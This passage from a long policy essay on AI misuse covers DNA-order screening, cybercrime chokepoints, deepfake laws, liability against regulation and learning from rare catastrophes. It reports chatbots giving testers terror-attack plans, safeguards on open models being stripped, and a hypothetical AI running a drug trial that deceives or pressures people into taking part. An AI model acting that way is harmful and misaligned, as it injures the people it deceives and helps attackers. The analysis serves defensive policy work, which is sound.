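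The law is still incomplete and varies by jurisdiction. At the start of 2026, the United States still had no replacement rules for federally funded buyers. Early that year, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require American suppliers to carry out checks. Britain has published voluntary guidance for suppliers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a law on biotechnology, but they will not apply unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. Researchers who tested the existing checks have also found gaps, and suppliers have since narrowed some of them.

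A legal duty would probably matter more for DNA suppliers than it did for Civitai. Checking costs a supplier money and delays customers, so a conscientious firm risks losing business to a careless one. Public anger would do little to correct this, because a careless supplier's customers are scientists who want their DNA quickly, and nothing embarrassing appears on its website. A rule that covered every supplier would remove the careless firm's advantage, at least in countries that adopted it.

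Contract laboratories, which do experiments for paying customers, meet some of the conditions. Their staff deal with a customer over weeks and are trained to recognise dangerous work, and the laboratories risk their reputations and perhaps their licences if they do it. But they may not know what a project is for, and few countries require them to investigate a customer who asks for something not itself restricted.

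Most equipment makers are weaker chokepoints. An incubator has thousands of innocent uses, its maker may deal with the buyer only once, and laboratories resell old machines. Machines that make DNA are an exception, because the manufacturer can design them to check each sequence before producing it, so the checks continue after the sale. These machines are still rare compared with incubators, so governments could require such checks before the machines become common.

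### Intermediaries in cyber crime

An AI company is in some ways better able to cut off abuse than a DNA supplier. An attacker who uses its model for a long operation sends many requests, and the company can close the account at any point. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity and has blocked suspected weapons research. But an AI company can't refuse every suspicious request without also turning away defenders.

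The banned customer can also come back through one of the illegal resellers that the NCSC described. Banning single accounts is then less useful, because the reseller can supply another. But a reseller with 500 customers is also a chokepoint, because an AI company that can link the reseller's accounts to each other can cut off all 500 customers at once. The number of linked accounts the company closes is then a better measure of success than the number of bans.

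Attackers need servers as well. Most hosting firms respond to complaints because they want to keep their other customers and their network connections, but some make ignoring complaints part of the service they sell. Governments can try to put pressure on such firms through sanctions, as the United States, Britain and Australia did in February 2025 against Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied the ransomware gang LockBit. Sanctions discourage law-abiding companies from dealing with the host, but they don't deter customers who are already criminals.

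Payments have long been the most promising target. In 2011 a team of computer scientists led by Kirill Levchenko bought goods advertised in spam emails and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the advertised drugs, fake luxury goods and software. Spammers could replace a blocked website within hours, but finding a new bank took much longer. Civitai found the same difference between losing a host and losing card payments.

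Ransomware gangs avoid banks by demanding cryptocurrency, but they usually want to exchange it for ordinary money eventually. The United States sanctioned one exchange they used, Garantex, in 2022, and police seized its website in March 2025. Its operators soon launched a successor, Grinex. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Pressure on exchanges may have contributed, but so did police action against the gangs and victims' growing refusal to pay.

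All of this assumes the attacker wants to be paid. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through companies around the world, locking their computers and demanding a ransom. The German email provider that hosted the attackers' address closed it the same day, so victims could no longer contact them. This would have threatened an ordinary gang's whole business, but it made no difference to these attackers, whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, because the program destroyed data and they had no real interest in the ransom. The White House put the damage at over $10 billion.

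Pressure on payment companies therefore does not reach the attackers most likely to cripple essential services on purpose, because states pay their hackers salaries and terrorist groups may want the damage itself. It still protects hospitals from criminal gangs, which can kill people unintentionally by locking patient records for ransom. Hosting and AI companies can refuse to serve attackers whether they want money or destruction, but a host has little time to notice an attacker who needs a server for only one night.

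### When the attacker has the model

People can run an open-weight model without an account, so the company that made it cannot cut them off for misuse, whether they are making deepfakes or planning a biological or cyber attack. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are therefore no longer enough for AI that could help with weapons of mass destruction.

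Cloud companies can cut off some users of open models, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own and many users rent it. But a cloud company does not normally read what its customers type, and it sees much the same activity whether a model is writing an attack or a sales report. It could inspect every customer's work only by giving up the privacy that hospitals and banks pay for. Fewer users will also need to rent computing power as smaller models catch up with today's large ones.

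Losing the AI company as a chokepoint matters least when an attacker still depends on other suppliers or services. A person can make deepfakes at home without anyone's permission, but a business that sells them needs advertising and a way to take payments. Someone with an open model's advice on making a virus still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work, so checks by DNA suppliers become more important once such a model is public. A cyber attacker who has the model and wants only destruction may need little more than an internet connection and a few rented or hijacked servers, so victims would have to rely mostly on their own security.

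## What can law do after the harm, and where does it run out?

No company is in a position to refuse an attacker who runs an open model at home and buys nothing suspicious. After he has done the harm, the law can still order a website to take something down, send him to prison or make someone pay. Legislators have passed laws of this kind for intimate deepfakes, and most of them are less than two years old.

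### Four kinds of law against deepfakes

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 gave websites and apps that carry users' posts a year to create a way for people to report intimate images of themselves, real or fake. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. The FTC (2026) announced that enforcement had started on 19 May, the week after its chairman wrote to 15 large companies reminding them of the deadline. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

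So far the FTC seems to have relied mainly on letters. It warned 12 companies that run undressing services because they appeared to give victims no way to request removal. It did not object to their making the pictures, so such a company could apparently meet the demand by adding a form to its website. The FTC also told them the letter was not a formal finding against them. In September, it asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The victim therefore has to find the picture, request its removal and check that the platform has complied. If somebody posts an altered version, she may have to start again, because it is not an identical copy.

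The same Act also makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate deepfake of a real person without consent. The first person convicted was James Strahler of Ohio, who harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, reports that Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and sent one woman's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father.

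*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars for 15 Years* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in September 2026. Most of the 15 years must come from his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, because the Act's maximum is two years for images of an adult and three for images of a child. Local police had already brought minor charges against him twice, and he kept harassing women after his release. Imprisonment stops a man like this from harassing more women, even if the threat of it did not deter him.

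Most people who make deepfakes run little risk of prison. If one in 10,000 served two years, the average penalty would be less than two hours in prison per offender. Prosecutors can do more by targeting the websites where many offenders publish. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that carried fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

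Compensation is the least developed of the four. Congress created a right to sue over real intimate images in 2022, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* explains that suing is often impractical because it is slow and expensive, it can force the victim to relive what happened, and she may not know who published the picture.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the Senate passed in January 2026, would remove some of these obstacles. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, it would let people sue over sexual deepfakes under a pseudonym and claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still stalled in the House on 17 November, when Hilton,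 who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, went to the Capitol to ask for a vote. A fixed sum spares victims from proving what they lost, but it does not help them find the person who made the deepfake, and a schoolchild who made one is unlikely to be able to pay.

California's *AB621*, in force since January 2026, goes further by letting victims sue anyone who knowingly facilitates the abuse or recklessly helps with it. These people are often easier to find and richer than the deepfake's maker. The Daily Journal reports a maximum award of $50,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

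The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 827* (2025) lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator if somebody used it to make an intimate deepfake and the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". Victims may sue too, and a court may award them punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant and discourage others.

The Act's wording leaves much for judges to settle. The reasonable-safeguards condition appears in the paragraph on the attorney general but not in the one on victims, so a literal reader could conclude that a developer with excellent safeguards still owes a victim damages. The Act does not define a reasonable safeguard, so it is hard to know whether a filter that any user can switch off would count. It is also unclear who the developer is when a hobbyist has retrained someone else's open model.

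A lawsuit may answer some of these questions. In July 2026, five young women who were suing xAI over sexual images made with Grok added Stability AI as a defendant, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. They allege that Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion openly even though it knew the training data included child abuse images, and that it later weakened the protections in version 2.0 because users disliked them. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who release such models without safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to the harm, which is close to what a plaintiff has to prove in a negligence case. Even if the suit fails, it could be useful because a court can order Stability AI to hand over its records. Researchers have had to infer from outside what the company did to its filters.

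Minnesota tried a simpler approach and banned "nudification" technology. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, says such apps and Grok deserve social shunning but thinks xAI is right because the ban is so broad.

### When is it better to sue than to regulate?

The law can get people to take care by making them pay for harm or by telling them in advance how to avoid it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified four factors that determine which is better.

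The first factor in his account is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever creates the risk, which is sensible unless an official understands it better, in which case a safety rule is better.

The second factor is whether the injurer can pay. Someone who owns $10,000 loses no more by causing $10 million of harm than by causing $10,000, so the threat of liability gives him too little reason to be careful. Liability also fails if the injurer expects to escape a lawsuit, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace.

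Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too.

The table applies the four factors to three kinds of misuse. In a ransomware attack, a hospital that neglected its security could be a defendant along with the gang, because it also contributed to the harm.

| Factor | Intimate deepfake | Ransomware attack on a hospital | Engineered epidemic |
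|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The maker, who knows he has no consent | The hospital, about its own systems; the state, about the gangs | Developers, about their models; governments, about pathogens and threats |
| Can the injurer pay? | A company can, a teenager can't | The hospital often can, through insurance | Nobody can |
| Is a suit likely? | Seldom against the maker | Not against a gang abroad; quite often against the hospital | Doubtful, since the source may stay unknown |
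| Which costs less to administer? | Liability, because nobody could inspect every picture | Liability for unusual failures, rules for basic security | Rules, if only a few firms need inspecting |

For deepfakes, the comparison supports roughly what legislators have done, which is to impose liability and punishment on individuals and set rules for large platforms. For ransomware, it suggests putting legal pressure on hospitals and software makers, because courts can reach them. A hospital can protect its patients' records and the patients can't, which is a reason to hold it responsible even though this looks unfair to the victim of a crime.

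The engineered epidemic is the hard case because the factors conflict. An AI company knows much more than any official about what its model can do, which is a reason to let it choose its own precautions. But it could not pay for the damage from an epidemic and might never be sued, which are reasons to regulate it. Shavell expected that the best arrangement would often combine regulation and liability, with rules setting a minimum and liability encouraging people to do better where they know more than the regulator.

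### Why the threat of paying fails for catastrophes

Shavell's second and third factors can go into one formula. A company that cared only about money would choose precautions to minimise

x + q × p(x) × min(H, A)

where x is its spending on precautions, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of spending, H is the harm, A is everything the company owns, and q is the chance that victims sue and win. The cost to society is x + p(x) × H.

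Suppose an epidemic would kill 340,000 people. At $10 million for each life, the figure economists use for small risks, H is $3.4 trillion. A precaution costing $100 million would cut the chance of the epidemic from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. That reduction is worth $340 million to society, so the company ought to buy the precaution. But if the company owns $50 billion and has an even chance of losing in court, the precaution reduces the damages it can expect to pay by only $2.5 million. A company worth $1 trillion would save $50 million, which is still less than the precaution costs, so it wouldn't buy it either.

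When an undressing service harms one woman, H is small enough for a large company to pay, so the problem is that q is too low. Better procedures, such as a right to sue under a pseudonym, can raise q, but they can't make a company able to pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

The attackers are even less able to pay. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in Tokyo, went bankrupt the next year without enough money to compensate its victims, and in 2008 Japan passed a law to pay them from public funds. Those crimes killed a few dozen people, but after an epidemic the taxpayers funding such a scheme would be victims too.

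Prison does not depend on the offender's wealth, but it only partly fills the gap. It works partly by deterring people and partly by locking up those who would otherwise offend again. Locking Strahler up protected his victims, but that is no use against somebody who needs to succeed only once. Deterrence fails against an attacker who expects to die, and it is weak against hackers who work for a state. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but they were in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

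Investigators may also be unable to identify the attacker. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to prepare charges against a scientist at a US Army laboratory, and he killed himself before they were filed. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. With a transmissible pathogen, the first victims might have infected others long before anyone suspected an attack.

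Victims suing an AI developer would have to show even more. They would need to know which model the attacker used, and a model that runs on his own computer leaves no record with the company. They would normally also have to show that the attacker would have failed without that model. If three similar models were free to download, each developer could reply that he would have used another. This is the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument again, as a legal defence, and it might succeed for all three developers even though their models together made the attack possible.

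Courts have dealt with a similar problem before. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard a case about DES, a drug that had caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it. The daughters could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills decades earlier, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its market share. A judge could perhaps use downloads in the same way to divide liability among AI developers. But the makers of DES all sold the same product, whereas one language model may give much better help with a virus than another.

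Finally, the people with the strongest claims would be dead. Their families could sue over the deaths, but a severe epidemic can kill whole families, and the courts would have to handle hundreds of thousands of claims while short of staff.

### Making developers pay before the disaster

These failures all come from waiting for the catastrophe, so some lawyers would make developers pay earlier, for example by requiring them to buy insurance. Insurers charge careless customers more, which gives a developer a reason to take precautions now even if the harm would come in ten years. An insurer may also inspect the developer's safeguards, as a regulator would.

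Nuclear power is the usual precedent. American law requires the operator of a plant to carry $500 million of private insurance. After a large accident anywhere in the country, every operator must also contribute to a common fund, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. The shared fund gives each operator an interest in the others' safety. In exchange, the law caps operators' liability at that total.

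Insurance guarantees money only up to the policy's limit. In the earlier example, even if victims were certain to win, taking the precaution would save the developer only $1.6 million in premiums on $16 billion of cover, so it would still not spend $100 million on it. Insurers also avoid risks that could ruin them. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack, and its insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, but Lloyd's of London has since required many cyber policies to exclude the most serious attacks by states. A hospital's policy may therefore cover an attack by a criminal gang but not a state attack that disables the whole country.

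Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for, or would leave no working court to order payment. Because nobody could collect damages after such a harm, he wants courts to charge developers for the risk in smaller cases, where an AI system has hurt somebody and the developer can still pay. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Compensation would cover their illness, and punitive damages would be added for the risk that the same fault could have led to a disaster.

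In an invented cyber case, an open model has a 10% chance of helping somebody attack a clinic, causing $10 million in losses, and a one-in-100,000 chance of helping somebody cripple essential services, causing $3.4 trillion in harm. The expected losses are $1 million from the small attack and $34 million from the large one. To make the developer bear the whole risk in advance, a court hearing the clinic's case must award $340 million in punitive damages on top of the $10 million in compensation, or $34 for each dollar. Weil's full formula also accounts for how much the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would have reduced the large risk. He would hold even careful developers liable and require them to insure against these awards.

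This is the best answer so far to the problem of the bankrupt defendant, but it depends on someone being able to estimate the chance of disaster at, say, one in 100,000. In the forecasters' panel on epidemics, the upper quartile of the estimates was 200 times the lower. If two expert witnesses disagreed by that much, one estimate would support an award of $340 million and the other an award of $1.7 million, and a jury would have no good way to choose between them.

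American law is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 34 times the compensation. The proposal might survive because the Court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that could have happened rather than the harm that did, but a legislature would probably have to authorise it.

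The method also works only after a smaller case in which somebody was hurt, because a developer whose model nearly caused a disaster but injured nobody normally owes no damages. Such cases occur every week in cyber attacks. In biology, the first successful attack with an AI model's help might be the catastrophe itself. A regulator could fill this gap by fining developers for near misses, such as a foiled plot in which a model had given real help.

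Open developers have the most to lose from liability for misuse. A company that runs its own model can lower its insurance premium by monitoring users, but a developer who has published the weights can't monitor them and would still be liable for strangers' crimes for as long as anyone kept a copy. Many open developers give their models away, so they have no income from them to pay for insurance. A university group would probably stop releasing capable models, and researchers who need to examine how such models work would lose access to them.

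Weil's supporters can reply that the risk exists whether or not the developer pays for it, and that if the developer doesn't, the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. If open models are worth more to the public than they earn for their developers, a government can subsidise the insurance, which at least makes the cost visible. An open developer could still lower the premium before release, for instance by removing dangerous biology from the training data.

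I find no equally good reply to the problem of foreign developers.

The most capable open models come from Chinese companies, and an American court can't easily collect from a company with no property in the United States. A scheme that bound only American developers could leave users with models whose makers had no reason to be careful. Courts could still reach American companies that host those models or build products on them.

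### Rules that act beforehand

The European Union has the stronger of the two main sets of rules that apply before harm. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights excuses a provider from some paperwork but not from these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

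These powers avoid several of the problems with liability. The Commission does not have to wait for a victim or prove that a model caused an attack, and a company can pay a fine of 3%. But Stable Diffusion and the best-known biological design tools needed far less computing than the threshold, and the design tools may be too specialised to count as general-purpose models anyway. The Commission can add smaller general-purpose models to the list, but only if it knows about them.

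The American arrangement is a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which companies made safety commitments to President Trump. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six include no Chinese developer. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. An audit could still give insurers and courts evidence about which precautions are normal, and a company that ignored its auditor's warning would find it harder to argue that a later harm was unforeseeable.

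Once people have downloaded a model, these laws can do much less.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it can do about a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | People who publish images; platforms | Punish the publisher and remove the images, but leave the model |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers, providers and makers of deepfakes | Make them pay for what somebody did with it |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Fine the provider and stop further distribution |
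| White House accord | The companies that signed | Nothing directly |

The AI Act allows the Commission to ask for a model's recall, but a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who retrains the model to remove its safeguards will also usually escape the provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

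A law that targets the copy itself has to ban possession. In 2025 the British government proposed a possession offence for AI models designed to produce child abuse images. Police who find one on a suspect's computer would not need to prove that he had used it. The ban is workable because a model built for that purpose has no innocent use. American constitutional law may leave less room for such a ban, since Cole reports that a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that people may possess AI-generated abuse images at home if no real child appears in them.

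People use the same general language models for homework that an attacker could use to help make a virus, so a ban on possessing them would criminalize millions of harmless users. Legislators can more easily forbid what an attacker does with a model's advice. In the United States, possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon already carries a sentence of up to life in prison, whether or not AI helped to make it, but to stop an attack, the police have to find the person before he releases the agent.

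## Can defences be learned from failure when failures are rare and large?

Some of the progress against deepfakes came from being able to correct mistakes. People working against them have had thousands of chances, and when a measure failed, they could usually see why, and society could still try another. Defenders against weapons may not have that advantage, since anyone defending against an engineered epidemic, for example, may have to succeed the first time.

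### What frequent failures taught

Suppose a website receives 1,000 reports of intimate deepfakes in a month, changes its rules, and receives 900 the next month. If the reports are independent, chance alone would produce a fall that large only about 1% of the time, so the site learns within weeks that something has probably improved. Now suppose a country suffers one catastrophic attack every 20 years on average. To detect a 10% improvement with the same confidence, the country would have to count about 1,000 attacks before the change and 900 after it, which would take about 40,000 years.

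Deepfake failures were also visible, because victims found the pictures and journalists found the companies that helped make them. Elliston Berry's family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove fake nudes of her, and the 48-hour removal deadline in the Take It Down Act addresses that complaint. Her case also gave Congress a reason to act, because a teenager describing what happened to her is much harder for a senator to ignore than an estimate of what might happen to somebody.

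Even so, people learned slowly and unevenly. Frequent failures show what needs fixing, but defences improve only if someone wants to fix it. Hugging Face still hosted undressing tools a year after journalists had sent it links to some, and Meta kept running advertisements from publishers it already knew about.

### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a theory of safety on this kind of learning. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he objected to the idea that nobody should try a new technology without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that "without error there is no learning" and that a society that refuses all new risks also keeps the old ones that new technology might have reduced. He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, the capacity to overcome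 unexpected difficulties after they occur.

Wildavsky developed the contrast between anticipation and resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to Short's review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky favoured anticipation when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, he thought society should rely more on resilience, because preventive measures may do more harm than good and use up resources that would have saved lives elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience against AI misuse follows similar reasoning.

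By this rule, much of cyber defence calls for anticipation. The NCSC could predict that attackers would exploit known weaknesses and knew that installing fixes would stop most of them. Biology is less clear, because nobody can predict which pathogen an attacker would choose, and that favours general preparations such as masks and hospital capacity. But DNA suppliers can check orders without predicting the exact pathogen, since they can look for all the organisms on a long list.

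The two conditions leave out the size of the harm, but Wildavsky did consider it. In the 1979 letter he wanted to guard in advance against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and leave the rest to resilience. In the book he again accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Anyone who quotes him against all precautions on biological weapons leaves out this exception.

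Wildavsky's argument also assumes that society can try things on a small scale. Short quotes him as saying that people must "sample the unknown in small doses" to keep their ability to cope with surprises. OpenAI's gradual release of DALL-E 2 fits that description fairly well, since the company could add users slowly and stop if something went wrong. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone full access at once and can't withdraw it. His theory therefore gives some support to testing a capable model with a few users first, even if the developer intends to release it openly later.

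One of Short's main criticisms is that trial and error may benefit people on average while the errors harm people who never agreed to the risk. Wildavsky inferred from the long improvement in safety that the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short's other main criticism is that some of this improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation.

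Yet Short agreed with him about biotechnology. In 1990 he thought the "genie" was already out of the bottle and that policy could do little except demand responsible behaviour and cope with the results. That judgement looks too gloomy now, because a supplier can refuse to make a dangerous piece of DNA even though the knowledge of how to make it has been public for decades.

### Why people neglect what has never happened

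In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience with them. This is a better reason for anticipation than Wildavsky's two conditions. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, since people are uncertain about most new things and often learn about them safely by trying them.

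Wiener's title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it. Societies can learn to overcome that problem through repeated experience, as fishing villages do when they agree on limits. In what he calls a tragedy of the uncommons, the disaster is too rare for people to learn from, and they neglect it for three reasons. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no example to recall. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, which he calls mass numbing. And the people who create the risk have too little reason to fear punishment, since a catastrophe may leave nobody able to punish them.

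He expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern with dangers people have experienced. He also warns that badly chosen precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating the harm from advanced AI, describes a related mistake: inferring future risks only from past experience. It calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one.

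The past record can badly mislead about the risk of rare, large attacks. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, so the average toll is 10,000 deaths a year. In 82% of 20-year periods, no such attack happens, and an analyst who relies only on the record puts the risk at zero. If one attack happens, the same analyst puts the yearly chance at 5%, five times too high. Governments that estimate risk this way will probably do too little before the first attack and may do too much after it. Twenty years without an attack would be weak evidence of safety, because even if the yearly chance were 14%, about one in 20 such periods would have no attack.

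*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, comes close to this mistake. It argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical, and it cites terrorists' preference for cheap and reliable technology. That preference is a good reason to expect more AI-assisted bombings than AI-assisted epidemics, but chatbots are also cheap and easy to adapt. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram who said the group had started using AI years earlier. If AI also made biological weapons cheaper and more reliable, terrorists with the same preference would start to favour them.

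### The argument from the easier case

The Grok episode is the evidence most often cited for the view that a society that can't stop deepfakes won't stop anything worse. In December 2025, users discovered that xAI's chatbot would undress real people in uploaded photographs. In the busiest hour anyone measured, in January 2026, it produced 7,751 sexualised images. Governments reacted within days, but in different ways. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's regulator opened an investigation, the French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carried the images, and the European Commission told X to keep its documents. xAI then blocked the images only in countries where they were illegal.

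Hodes's pessimistic argument in Just Security starts from this episode. He blames a lack of channels for coordinating a response across borders, rather than a lack of political will, and proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data on serious incidents within 24 to 48 hours.

This diagnosis weakens his own comparison with weapons, because those channels are better developed for weapons than they were for Grok. Hodes himself mentions that countries in the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, have a 24-hour network for urgent requests. For epidemics, countries must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could become an international emergency. Neither arrangement guarantees a good response, as Covid-19 showed, and neither would stop a company from offering a dangerous model.

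A more general reply is that people try harder when the stakes are higher. xAI let users make undressed images of strangers partly because it did not treat this as a serious danger, whereas no large AI company is that casual about helping someone cause a plague. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that the leading laboratories have recently been hiring people to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and have given grants to outside groups in the same field. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic uses automated systems to screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons and can close the accounts involved.

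Brobst thinks the companies have focused too much on these threats and done too little about guns and explosives, which already kill thousands of people a year. Recent tests suggest he is right about the neglect. According to Juelich, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism.

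These failures count against the companies, but at least for bombings, they also fit the claim that companies put more effort into preventing harms they see as more serious. The plans for attacking the grid are more worrying, because a long power cut is one of the catastrophes the companies are supposed to take seriously.

The reply is much weaker for open models. The Centre for Future Generations found large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, while AISI found that the safeguards on two other Chinese open models hardly slowed its testers. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic argued in a report the following month that the model posed a major risk of cyber attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason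 to say this, but once a model is downloaded, its developer can't screen how it is used or close the user's account.

Governments have also done less than the stakes seem to warrant. The United States has left its DNA rules unfinished and wound down mRNA vaccine projects. Wiener's account may help explain why governments differ from the leading laboratories. The laboratories employ experts whose job is to think about disasters that haven't happened, while legislators answer mainly to voters, who have experienced deepfakes but not an AI-assisted plague.

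Average effort across developers is also the wrong measure, for deepfakes as well as weapons, because one careless developer can be enough to cause the harm. Several companies had image generators in December 2025, and most did not offer to undress strangers in photos, but one did. The argument from the easier case therefore does not predict how careful developers will behave, though it does somewhat better for the least careful one.

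### Why cyber falls between the two

Defenders against cyber attacks get far more practice than defenders against biological ones. Criminals attack companies every day, the companies usually survive, and software makers fix the flaws the attackers used. A period of bad attacks can therefore leave everybody better protected.

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested how well this works. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, had written that openly releasing Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He argued that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level without causing much visible damage. He wrote that people who feared open models had in effect predicted crippled infrastructure, which was a falsifiable claim, and that they were "set up to be wrong".

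Critical flaws in widely used software then emerged in a rush, and reported hacks increased, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the whole industry changes how it handles software. He still thinks people are good at muddling through, and he distinguishes technology companies having to work much harder from public infrastructure failing.

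Lambert deserves credit for saying what would prove him wrong, but we can learn little from a short quiet period. If the chance of an attack that crippled essential services were 20% a year, two months would still pass without one 96% of the time. The quiet weeks after the release of GLM-5.3 were good evidence against the immediate chaos some people had predicted, but almost no evidence about an attack that might come once in five years.

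Lambert also describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and each extra step like this gives defenders another chance to notice and respond.

That chance disappears when many organisations fail together. Wildavsky argued that backups protect a system by dividing the risk, but only if a part and its backup fail independently. According to Short, that condition is critical because large, tightly connected systems are prone to accidents. Suppose a hospital's main computer system and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing each year. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If half of each system's risk comes from a flaw in software they share, this happens about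 once in 200 years.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused a failure of this kind by sending its customers a faulty update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. Engineers could repair the machines because nobody was trying to stop them. An attacker who used the same route could destroy data and interfere with repairs, and defenders' long experience with separate attacks would only partly help.

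### A disaster written up in advance

Instead of waiting for a catastrophe, people can conduct a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that it has already happened and ask what caused it. Casper, Kamachee and two colleagues did this in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which the Belfer Center published in October 2026. The paper uses current evidence to examine how particular mistakes by AI developers, the companies that distribute models, and governments could contribute to a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur and with two invented scenarios.

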